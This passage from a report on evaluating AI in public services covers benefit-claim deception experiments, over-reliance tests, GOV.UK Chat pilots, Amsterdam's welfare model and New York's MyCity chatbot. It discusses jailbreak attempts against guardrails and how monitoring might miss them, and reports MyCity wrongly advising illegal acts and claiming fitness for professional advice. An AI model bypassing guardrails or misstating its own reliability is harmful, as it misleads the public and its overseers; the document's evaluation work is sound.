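Each participant would receive a card describing a household, such as one with £5,300 in savings when the limit is £5,000, and use the system to make a claim for that household. The researchers would know the correct decision and could check everything the participant told the system against the card. They would randomly assign participants to one of three kinds of payment.

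| Payment | Reason to try hard | Reason to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Weak | None |
| Fee plus a bonus if the decision is correct | Strong | None |
| Fee plus the same bonus if the claim succeeds | Strong | Strong, if the household is ineligible |

Comparing the flat fee with the bonus for success would mix up the effects of effort and deception, because people with money at stake also read the questions more carefully. The bonus for a correct decision also encourages careful reading, but gives people no reason to deceive. Suppose that 400 people with ineligible households receive each kind of bonus, and the system wrongly approves 24 claims (6 per cent) when the bonus is for a correct decision and 72 (18 per cent) when it is for success. The 12-point difference measures how much a reason to deceive increases wrongful awards.

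Eligible households provide a check on the experiment. For them, the correct decision is also a successful claim, so both bonuses reward the same result. If success rates for these households differ between the two bonuses by more than chance would explain, participants have probably misunderstood the payments.

The cards would also show how people got round the rule. Some might state a false figure, leave out an account or reword the claim until the system accepted it. The researchers should explain the payments and any penalties but should not tell people to cheat, because that would turn the experiment into a red-team exercise, which would show what people can do rather than what they choose to do.

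The office could test the effect of audits in the same way. Each participant might start with £6 and gain £2 for a successful claim, but lose the full £8 if an audit caught them lying. A participant with an ineligible household would keep £6 by being honest. If a lie always worked unless there was an audit, lying would pay more on average only when the chance of an audit was below 25 per cent. Researchers could set the chance at 10 per cent for one group and 40 per cent for another, to see whether people are more likely to lie when lying pays more on average.

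Participants can't learn many tricks in one session. Researchers could imitate how claimants learn from each other by letting each group leave advice for the next. If wrongful awards rise from group to group, the system is likely to become less accurate as claimants share what works.

As in Nairobi, the stakes would be small. Participants would also face no prosecution and might treat the task as a game, which could make them more likely to lie than real claimants. The results would therefore be more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting the rate of fraud in the live service. The office could test, for example, whether asking for a bank statement reduces wrongful awards, and how many eligible people give up because of the request.

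## Experiments with officials who use or oversee AI

When a public body admits that its AI makes mistakes, it often adds that an official will check the output. That assurance is a prediction about how officials will behave, so it needs testing.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is piloting an AI tool that suggests what to black out in records before HHS releases them to the public. The *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* says that human analysts review and approve every suggestion. It also reports that the tool made 148,813 redactions in about eight hours. An analyst who spent five seconds on each would need about 207 hours, or more than five working weeks, to check them all. HHS found no unredacted names or addresses in the pages that people reviewed. That is good evidence about the tool, but it doesn't show whether the analysts would have noticed a mistake.

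Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service decides who may not work with children. Illingworth (2026) reports in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* that the service's caseworkers now start about 1,200 cases a month with an AI-written summary of the evidence, and that nobody has published how often the summaries are right. A caseworker who reads the summary first may not think to look for evidence it left out.

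### How review can fail

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of over-reliance, acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system failed to flag. In a benefits office, a caseworker might refuse an eligible claimant because the AI recommended it, or pay a claimant who has an undeclared bank account because no warning appeared. A test with only false warnings would miss the second mistake.

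Selective acceptance means that officials follow AI advice when it fits what they already believe. A caseworker who thinks self-employed people hide their income might accept every warning about them and question warnings about everyone else. Her overall override rate could still look reasonable. Officials can also override the AI without good reason, replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

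Some failures come mostly from workload and procedure rather than from what officials think of the AI. If a caseworker has seven minutes for each claim and must spend 15 minutes explaining each override in writing, she may approve claims in bulk to meet her target. Training her to spot AI errors wouldn't help, because she isn't looking at the files.

### Caseworkers and a chatbot that was sometimes wrong

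Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but don't decide the claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, which the researchers based on errors that government auditors commonly find. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers wrote the suggestions into the test in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 per cent.

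The control group got 49 per cent of the questions right, and the caseworkers with suggestions averaged 70.4 per cent. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a report on a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles, also gives an average gain of 40 per cent. But an average gain can hide what happens when the chatbot is wrong. The table shows how often caseworkers answered correctly on the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion. The last column is derived from the other three.

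| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

If a is the chatbot's accuracy on easy questions, caseworkers get 85.4a + 29.7(1 − a) per cent of them right, and they break even with the unaided 75 per cent when a is about 0.81. A chatbot that is right half the time would help caseworkers a great deal with hard questions but seriously reduce their accuracy on easy ones. An office could limit this harm by offering suggestions only on subjects its staff find difficult. The break-even figure for easy questions is rough, because only four of the 35 questions were easy.

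The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. Experience made little difference to the caseworkers' scores. Even when every suggestion was correct, they ignored some and got only 65 per cent of the hard questions right.

Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to use Google or other tools. In an office, a caseworker could check the policy manual, so she might catch more mistakes if she had the time. But real clients' questions are less tidy. The chatbot that inspired the study scored 85 per cent on multiple-choice questions but 76 per cent on a sample of the same questions in open-ended form.

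One possible remedy, which Gosciak and colleagues are studying, is to quote the relevant policy beside each suggestion, but an experiment with doctors gives reason for caution. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 doctors raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with a language model's help. When the doctors had been wrong and the model's advice was right, they adopted it 77 per cent of the time with a supporting citation and 34 per cent without one. When they had been right and the advice was wrong, they resisted it 35 per cent of the time with a citation and 92 per cent without one. Differences between the questions may explain some of the gap, but the doctors seem to have taken a citation as a reason to trust the answer instead of using it to check the answer.

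### Overseeing a discriminatory system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on whether professionals would correct a biased AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people to serve as applicants, who did timed sums and played a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay. They then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, chose one from each pair to hire or lend to, and earned more if the chosen applicant did well.

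The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to work with no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They told the third group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference, and the professionals gave the two AIs' recommendations equal weight. They tended to favour women when they had no AI, showed no such preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women and Italians with the generic AI. But even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Officials who rely too much on a biased system can therefore still make too little use of an accurate one.

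In an experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals who preferred men or Germans chose them more often, but this effect was just as strong without any AI. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers bring their biases with them, but it does not show that AI advice makes those biases worse. This is weaker than Gaudeul and colleagues' conclusion that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences.

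*'Just like I thought'*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, provides more direct evidence of selective acceptance. Dutch police officers received recommendations from a mock system on where to patrol or how to act. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the advice had no effect on their trust. Relying on intuition in this way could help an officer with good judgement correct a faulty system, but it could also lead a prejudiced officer to reject a fair one.

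A benefits office could test for selective acceptance by changing one detail in a file. Suppose 200 reviewers see the same wrong recommendation to refuse a claim, but half see a British claimant and half see a foreign one. If 50 reviewers in the British group correct the mistake and only 35 in the foreign group do, the gap is larger than chance would usually produce. The office should repeat the test with other files, since one file might be unusual.

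### Planting errors

The most direct way to test reviewers is to slip outputs that are known to be wrong in among the ordinary ones, and count how many the reviewers correct. Let e be the model's error rate, d the share of errors that reviewers catch and f the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. If they properly fix every error they catch, then

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

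Suppose the model errs in 10 per cent of cases and reviewers catch 40 per cent of the planted errors. Errors then remain in 6 per cent of cases. If reviewers also overturn 5 per cent of the correct outputs, they add errors in another 4.5 per cent of cases. The total error rate is 10.5 per cent, slightly worse than the 10 per cent without review.

Review reduces errors only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f, where e is the model's error rate, d is the share of errors reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct outputs they overturn. Reviewers who reduce errors with one model can therefore increase them with a more accurate one. If a model errs 10 per cent of the time, reviewers who catch 40 per cent of errors and overturn 1 per cent of correct outputs remove 4 errors per 100 cases and add 0.9. If the model errs 2 per cent of the time, they remove 0.8 and add almost 1. An office might still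 keep the reviewers if the errors they remove are much more serious than the ones they add, so it should count wrongful refusals and minor mistakes separately.

The test needs a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 40 out of 100, their true detection rate probably lies between about 30 and 50 per cent. If they catch 8 out of 20, it could be from about 20 to 60 per cent.

Testers should plant errors that the model made in earlier tests, because errors they invent may be easier to spot. Some should be omissions, such as a missing warning. Planted errors should also be about as rare as errors in real work, since a reviewer who finds a mistake every few minutes will start looking for more. At a rate of 2 per cent, planting 100 errors requires 5,000 cases, or 100 cases for each of 50 reviewers. To protect claimants, the office can use closed cases, or hold back each decision that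 contains a planted error until a tester has corrected it.

### Matching the conditions of real work

Test results depend on who takes part. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy items, the predicted chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that, in earlier research, over-reliance was common among online workers paid to do unfamiliar tasks but weak or absent among experts doing tasks close to their own jobs.

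Gosciak and colleagues tested real caseworkers on realistic questions and found that wrong advice badly misled them. The caseworkers said that only about half the questions resembled their daily work. Expertise may protect officials on familiar cases but much less on unusual ones, where they are most likely to want help.

Workload changes the result too. A reviewer with half an hour for each file may catch errors that she would miss in seven minutes, so the test should use the office's real software, caseload and targets. It should also record how long each file stayed open, because someone who approves 30 claims in two minutes is probably not checking them, and a catch rate alone may not reveal that. Test length also matters. Gosciak and colleagues' participants answered faster as the questions went on, and 37 per cent failed a demanding attention check. The researchers kept these people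 in the main results because divided attention is probably closer to normal working life.

Officials who know that today's files contain planted errors will search for them. An office could agree the arrangements with staff representatives and tell staff that it plants errors during the year, without saying when. It could also compare an announced week with an unannounced one. If reviewers catch 70 per cent of errors in the announced week and 40 per cent in the unannounced one, the calculation should use 40 per cent.

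### The Redbox trial

Most government trials of AI with staff have focused on different questions. From December 2024 to March 2025, Britain's Department for Business and Trade trialled Redbox, an assistant based on a language model. Staff could upload documents and ask for summaries or search for information. The department's evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), published that September, assessed the tool's benefits and challenges and staff attitudes towards AI.

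*Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for evaluating Redbox. Staff would answer a survey before and after they got access to it, and keep a diary for a week. The evaluators would then compare Redbox with Microsoft's Copilot, partly through diaries and interviews with people who had both.

These methods can show what staff use a tool for, whether it meets their expectations and how much time they think it saves. They are poorly suited to detecting over-reliance, because officials can't record a mistake in a diary if they haven't noticed it. They also can't separate justified overrides from unjustified ones unless researchers know which outputs were right. The plan did not include planted errors.

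The Department for Business and Trade's separate trial of Copilot came closer. Its evaluators watched staff carry out tasks, partly because the department was concerned about bias in staff's reports about themselves. With a small change, such a session could test whether officials rely too much on AI. Evaluators could give 200 officials a long report and an AI summary of it, with one important figure wrong in half the summaries, and count how many of the officials' briefing notes repeat the mistake.

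A larger trial alone would not solve the problem. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covered 3,549 staff, but it relied on surveys, statistical analysis and interviews to assess efficiency, job satisfaction and the quality of work.

The Redbox evaluation came out 18 months after the trial ended. By then, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *From Redbox to Assist* (2026), the department had renamed the tool DBT Assist and rebuilt it around specific tasks. One of the new tools checks the quality of submissions. This tool is much easier to test than a general assistant, because testers can put known faults in a draft and see which ones remain.

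### Whether to rely on human review

An official can do things that a model may not be able to, such as phoning a claimant or recognising that a landlord's letter makes no sense. She can also explain the decision to the claimant and change it. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, accepts that oversight sometimes works and mentions British child welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice.

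The same article describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The Parliament Magazine article therefore calls for compulsory tests of oversight, which European law already requires for some AI systems. European Commission (2025) similarly concludes from the hiring and lending experiment that human oversight alone will not prevent discrimination. Walter (2023) would use human overseers only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand.

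Walter's condition may be too strict if it means removing the one person a claimant can appeal to, but it is a sensible condition for deploying a weaker model. Suppose an office will accept a final error rate of 2 per cent, and its reviewers never overturn a correct output. If the office assumes that reviewers catch 90 per cent of errors, it can accept a model that is wrong in 20 per cent of cases. If they actually catch 40 per cent, that model will lead to 12 wrong decisions in every 100. To stay within its limit, the office would need a model that is wrong in no more than about 3.3 per cent of cases.

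## Pilots and staged release

Pilot users have their own needs, so the team doesn't have to invent tasks for them. A staged release repeats a pilot with larger groups, and the team decides after each stage whether to continue. GOV.UK Chat went through several such stages on its way to public release. A welfare model in Amsterdam passed its early tests but failed its first live trial.

### GOV.UK Chat from 2023 to 2026

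The Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first prototype in July 2023. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes five short phases of testing. The first three were internal. Experts marked answers to help the team choose the system's components. Colleagues from across government tried to break the system and found some weaknesses, which the team then guarded against. A dozen users tried the system in the fourth phase, and the team invited 1,000 people to the fifth.

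Nearly 70 per cent of the 157 survey respondents found the answers useful. The experts were less satisfied because the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK. In a few cases the system stated false information as fact, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users also dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name, an over-reliance that testing with a question set could not have revealed.

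Before the next pilot, GDS strengthened the guardrails with help from two groups of government specialists, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and what is now the AI Security Institute. Jailbreaks had worked in internal tests, and Government Digital Service warned the public that they could still happen. The pilot opened on the web in November 2024, with an opening message that offered help with business and trade. It recruited 10,136 users, who asked 23,838 questions. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) lists the research methods:

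- 99 remote usability tests, each with five timed tasks
- week-long diaries from 15 people, and 30 hours of video interviews and observation
- 576 survey responses, read alongside the 2,135 questions those people had asked
- marks for 419 conversations and 1,084 pairs of questions and answers
- analysis of 4,764 user journeys, and a close reading of 29 conversations

Some users got no answer because they phrased their questions in ways the system could not answer with confidence. The Government Digital Service therefore let the system ask clarifying questions. The team also changed the search step to favour current and authoritative pages, and had the system give partial answers when GOV.UK did not cover the whole question.

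A second pilot put the revised version in the GOV.UK app for four weeks in 2025. GDS had allowed for up to 2,000 users, but 641 took part and asked 2,670 questions. The team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the system's scope, observed 12 people and analysed 45 survey responses. Because an answer took 10.7 seconds on average, it also asked 144 people to compare different speeds. Satisfaction rose when answers came faster. GDS could show the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, but it would first have to redesign some of the guardrails and test them again.

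The Government Digital Service (GDS) announced the chatbot's launch in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026, in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users, who could opt in to the chatbot. This potential audience was almost 900 times as large as the group of 641 people who had used the chatbot in the app pilot.

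### How accurate the answers were

GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76 per cent in its earliest benchmark to 90 per cent by March 2026. It assesses answers with expert markers and automated tools, and counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. The remaining 10 per cent are not all false statements, because many of the "inaccurate" answers addressed only part of the question. An omission can also mislead a claimant, however.

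The system answers 88 per cent of the questions within its scope. If 90 per cent of those answers are accurate, about 79 per cent of in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9 per cent get an inaccurate one and 12 per cent get none.

Users' opinions barely changed as accuracy rose. In the app survey, 73 per cent found the tool useful and 64 per cent were satisfied, compared with nearly 70 and just under 65 per cent in the first experiment. But the app survey had only 45 responses, so its satisfaction figure could be wrong by about 14 percentage points in either direction, and the survey could have missed a real improvement.

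It is also unclear how much the chatbot adds to the existing website. The Government Digital Service (GDS) did not compare the first version with GOV.UK's search, because its measures of search satisfaction were unsuitable. GDS reported that later research found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing alone, but only "comparable to using GOV.UK Search". Users did find it a better starting point for exploring a subject, because it combined information from several pages.

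### The 508 jailbreak attempts

GDS counted 508 attempts to jailbreak the system during the two pilots, and reports that its guardrails stopped them all. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.6 per cent, or 1 in 170, on the chance that an attempt succeeds. At that rate, 10,000 attempts could include about 60 successes. The limit holds only if the attempts were independent and resembled later attacks, and if GDS counted every real attempt.

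The attempts were probably not independent, because people who try to jailbreak a chatbot often send several versions of the same trick. If 40 people made all 508 attempts, and each person's attempts were so similar that they would all succeed or all fail, there would be only 40 independent results and the limit would be 7.5 per cent.

The jailbreak attempts also tested two versions of the system. The app pilot, which used the newer version, produced about a tenth of all questions. If it also produced a tenth of the jailbreak attempts, only about 51 tested that version. Those 51 alone support a limit of about 6 per cent.

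The count could also be too low because a team that relies on its guardrails to identify attempts may miss the jailbreaks that get past them. Reading a random sample of the other conversations would help only a little. If reviewers read 1,000 of the about 26,000 other questions in the two pilots and found no successful jailbreak, the 3/n rule would still allow for up to 78 in the whole set. A better check would be to send in jailbreaks known to have worked on an unprotected copy of the system and see whether the monitoring recorded them.

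Pilot users may not resemble later attackers, so specialist testing is a better guide to what a determined attacker can do. The AI Security Institute's testing and a separate security check both found the chatbot resilient overall, but both came with a warning that nobody could guarantee every jailbreak would fail. The 508 failed attempts are good evidence that casual attacks rarely work, but they do not outweigh that warning.

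### Amsterdam's welfare model

When someone applies for social assistance in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would send investigators fewer people but find more real errors. Smart Check, which was trained on 3,400 past investigations, scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and number of recorded addresses.

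The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results and explains how the city measured fairness. For each group, the city calculated

wrongly flagged applicants ÷ all applicants in the group

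This came to 17.7 per cent for people without Dutch nationality and 13.7 per cent for Dutch nationals. The ranking was reversed when measured as the share of flagged people the model was wrong about, which was 33.3 per cent for those without Dutch nationality and 39.6 per cent for Dutch nationals. The city chose the first measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

To reduce the gap, the data scientists changed the weight given to each past case in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those of applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among cases that had not deserved it, they did the opposite. The gap almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model also appeared to be better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

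During the live pilot in the spring and summer of 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 applications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the model flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding the right ones. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

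The training data was probably part of the problem. More than half of the past cases in it had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A cutoff that suited the training data was therefore likely to flag too many ordinary applicants. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cutoff, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

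The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The performance claim is hard to check. Lighthouse says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, which left nothing to compare it with. According to the joint investigation, a person reviewed the same applications. But Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model, describes staff checking applications after the model had flagged them, which is not an independent comparison.

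The city's caution about bias is easier to defend, because the pilot was small. Suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the men. A rate 22 per cent higher for women would be about 17 per cent. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 11. The city would have needed about 2,200 people of each sex, nearly three times as many, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a gap.

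In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. The project manager had wanted another 12 months to improve it. The city council accepted the decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

In March 2022, a year before the pilot, an advisory council that included benefit recipients called for the project to end. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. A pilot could not have settled that objection, which was about whether the city should score applicants at all. When the city stopped the model, it returned to its caseworkers, whose decisions were also biased. By the city's own analysis, they were more likely to wrongly flag women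 and Dutch nationals.

### Singapore's chatbot

Singapore began publicly testing a government chatbot in August 2026. Its makers said it would not replace helplines or the officers who speak to the public, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). The Public Service Division's *Transforming how we work as One Public Service* says three public bodies developed it with OpenAI.

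The chatbot suggests government schemes that fit a person's circumstances. SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)* says that it does not decide who is eligible or submit applications, which rules out some serious failures, such as a jailbreak that changes a claim. But the chatbot could still fail to mention the right scheme, and someone who never hears about it is unlikely to report the mistake. The team could look for such cases by asking advisers to read a sample of conversations and list the schemes the chatbot should have mentioned. It should report the results separately for each language, since the page also warns that translations may be imperfect.

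HealthHub's *Why is Health Plan AI being introduced only as a beta feature* describes a six-month trial of another Singaporean service, starting in July 2026. After the trial, officials will decide whether to expand it. The stated purpose is to learn how users behave and how they receive the feature. This is useful, but a decision to expand would also need evidence that the advice is right.

### What pilots reveal and what they miss

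People in a pilot bring their own problems and their own words, so the GOV.UK Chat team discovered questions that its system couldn't interpret. Some pilot users also asked for something the designers had left out, which was to speak to an adviser who could see their personal records. GDS is now working on a way to transfer people to departments' support staff. A test with prepared tasks would probably have missed this request, because the testers would have written tasks that the system could do.

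But volunteers differ from the public. The GOV.UK app pilot used TestFlight, Apple's system for testing unfinished apps, so it left out people with Android phones and probably most people who find technology difficult. A benefits office could recruit some of its pilot users in job centres and advice centres, and have somebody there to help them if the system failed.

Attackers may also behave differently in a pilot. Someone who discovers a jailbreak when a service has 641 users may wait to use it until there are half a million. The slow spread of altered scores in Colombia suggests that strategic users may not adapt until a pilot is over. Amsterdam's pilot lasted only a few months, so few people would have applied twice and had a chance to adapt.

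Detecting rare harms takes far more cases than most pilots have. Even if none of the 1,338 answers reviewed in the app pilot had contained a dangerous error, the upper limit on the rate of such errors would still be about 1 in 450. If half a million people asked two questions each, more than 2,200 of the answers could be dangerous. The team can't lower this limit by counting unreviewed answers, because a wrong deadline looks like a right one in the usage records.

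### Three ways to run a pilot

| Design | What happens | What it shows well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open pilot | Anyone who is invited or interested can use the AI. | Real questions and unexpected uses | Whether users would have done just as well without it |
| Randomised rollout | Chance decides which people or offices get the AI first. | Whether the AI changes results | Rare harms, unless the rollout is very large |
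| Silent running | The AI processes real cases, but officials decide without seeing its output. | How its choices compare with officials' choices | How officials and the public would respond to it |

An open pilot is the easiest kind to organise, but it can expose the public to faults that cheaper tests would have caught. Wong (2026) reports in *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong* that Malaysia's MyGOV chatbot returned in August 2026, almost a year after inaccurate and nonsensical answers led to its shutdown. One of the original mistakes was about the communications minister's career. A short set of test questions could have found errors like that before anyone outside the team saw them.

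Silent running suits scoring models. Suppose a model and the caseworkers each flag 70 of the same 1,000 applications, and they agree on 40. The model alone then flags 30, the caseworkers alone flag another 30, and neither flags the remaining 900. Investigators can check all 100 flagged applications, without knowing who flagged each one, to see whether the model's 30 are better choices than the caseworkers' 30. They should also check a random 100 of the other 900. If 2 of these contain serious errors, both methods probably missed about 18 in total, though a sample this small gives only a rough estimate. Amsterdam's early test did part of this, without consequences for applicants.

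An assistant can also run silently. It could draft answers to questions from helpline callers, and experts could compare its drafts with what the staff said. But nobody would act on the drafts, so the test could not detect the kind of misunderstanding that led to poor results in the Oxford medical experiment.

A randomised rollout shows what happens when people act on the output, and it keeps a comparison group. Amsterdam went straight from its silent test to replacing the caseworkers' screening. If it had sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers, it could have compared the two methods over the same months. Groups of 800 would still have been too small to detect a modest bias.

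Randomising individual claims can fail if the same officials handle both groups, because they may pick up habits from the AI and apply them to claims without it. The public body can avoid this by assigning whole offices, but then it learns less from each claim, because claims handled in one office tend to have similar results. If each office handles m claims and r is the correlation between results in the same office, then

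effective number of claims = total claims ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

If a pilot covers 20 offices with 100 claims each, and outcomes within an office have a correlation of 0.05, the 2,000 claims provide about as much information as 336 independent ones. Adding offices therefore helps more than adding claims at the same offices.

A randomised rollout of GOV.UK Chat could test whether it relieves call centres, as the government hopes. Trendall reports the government's estimate that the chatbot could handle up to half of the queries at some centres that take about 100,000 calls a day. Some pilot users said it had saved them a call, but pilot users may have been unusually keen on it. GDS could offer the tool to a random half of app users and compare the number of calls from each half, if departments could lawfully match calls to users.

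The fair comparison would be between everyone offered the chatbot and everyone not offered it, because people who opt in may differ from those who don't. This comparison makes the effect harder to detect. Suppose that 30 per cent of app users would normally call within three months, that 20 per cent of those offered the chatbot use it, and that it cuts their calling rate by 5 percentage points. The calling rate among everyone offered the chatbot would then fall by only 1 point. Detecting that takes about 34,000 people in each group, which is feasible for an app with more than half a million users but not for a pilot with 641.

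### Deciding when to stop

A team that has spent years on a system will find it easier to stop if it has agreed beforehand what would count as failure. Love (2026) recalls in *10 things we learned running rapid AI experiments* that some early AI experiments at Britain's Department for Business and Trade overran because nobody had set clear measures for when to end them. The department's teams now write down the smallest useful test, the measures of success and a threshold for continuing. They also try to use realistic, up-to-date source material, because in early experiments they often couldn't tell whether a wrong answer came from the model or from an outdated document.

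For a benefits assistant, the threshold could require 90 per cent accuracy overall, at least 85 per cent for every language group and no more than a stated number of dangerous errors in a fixed-size sample. The team also needs to decide what to do if a group is too small for a clear result, as happened in Amsterdam. Extending the pilot for that group is reasonable, but extending it repeatedly until the figures look good is not, because chance will eventually produce a favourable result.

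Ending a pilot can be a success for testing, but other public bodies learn little from it if the reasons stay private. *Welfare system AI pilots dropped over 'false starts'* (Booth, 2025) reports that British ministers had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes for the welfare system by January 2025, which the public learned through freedom of information requests. Amsterdam was much more open. *The Limits of Ethical AI* (Lighthouse Reports) describes how the city gave journalists the model and its code. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned the totals. Another city considering a similar model can therefore study where this one went wrong.

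## What happened when systems went live

News reports can prove that a public service had a fault, but they are a poor guide to how often services fail, because correct answers are rarely reported. Some harm is also harder to spot than illegal advice, which anyone can screenshot and share. If a chatbot never mentions a benefit, a claimant may miss out on it without anyone noticing.

Suppose 10 services give plainly wrong answers and 20 others fail to mention help that people could get. If reporters expose half of the first group and 1 in 20 of the second, they publish five stories about wrong answers and one about omissions, although omissions are twice as common. Chatbots also get more scrutiny than scoring models, because any reporter can open one and type a question. Journalists could test Amsterdam's welfare model on real records only because the city cooperated.

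These reports are more useful for judging what a test could have found. If a reporter with no inside access exposes a fault with a few questions, the team that built the service could have done the same. Hindsight can make this judgement too harsh, because some test would nearly always have caught a known fault. A fairer standard is whether a tester had reason to run that test before anyone knew about the fault.

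### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City released the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages.

On 29 March 2024, the news outlets The Markup and THE CITY reported that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior*, a follow-up published days later, the chatbot said employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

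The faults were still there the next week, when the Associated Press questioned the chatbot on 3 April (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*). The chatbot suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that businesses didn't have to compost. It also said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten if it first checked the damage and told customers.

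Mayor Eric Adams accepted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online. He argued that letting users find problems was a normal part of developing new technology: "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done." One of his advisers compared the chatbot to early MapQuest, an online map service that had improved over time.

This defence is partly right, because real use can reveal questions that nobody expected, as it did in the GOV.UK Chat pilots. But the chatbot had been in use for five months when reporters found that it couldn't state the minimum wage correctly. Use improves a service only if somebody checks the answers. If the chatbot wrongly tells a restaurant owner that he can keep his staff's tips, he has no reason to report the mistake, and his staff may not know where he got the idea.

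City officials also knew about this kind of failure. At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that had given a customer wrong information about refunds. He said this "can't happen to government" and that the city's chatbot had earned people's trust. In the remarks The Markup published, neither Kim nor the contractor beside him gave an error rate. By contrast, the Government Digital Service measured the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat throughout its development.

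After the first report, the city put a stronger warning on the page, telling users to check the answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. The city later improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot accepted.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said he would end it to save money. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* reports that a member of his transition team had seen the news coverage and suggested cutting the chatbot as a possible saving. Mamdani put the cost at about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down, 22 months after the first report of illegal advice. Without a budget gap and a change of mayor, it might have stayed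 up longer.

### Tests that would have caught the errors

Ordinary questions were enough to produce all the main errors. The chatbot was meant to explain the rules for businesses, so a tester had an obvious reason to ask about wages, tips and cash.

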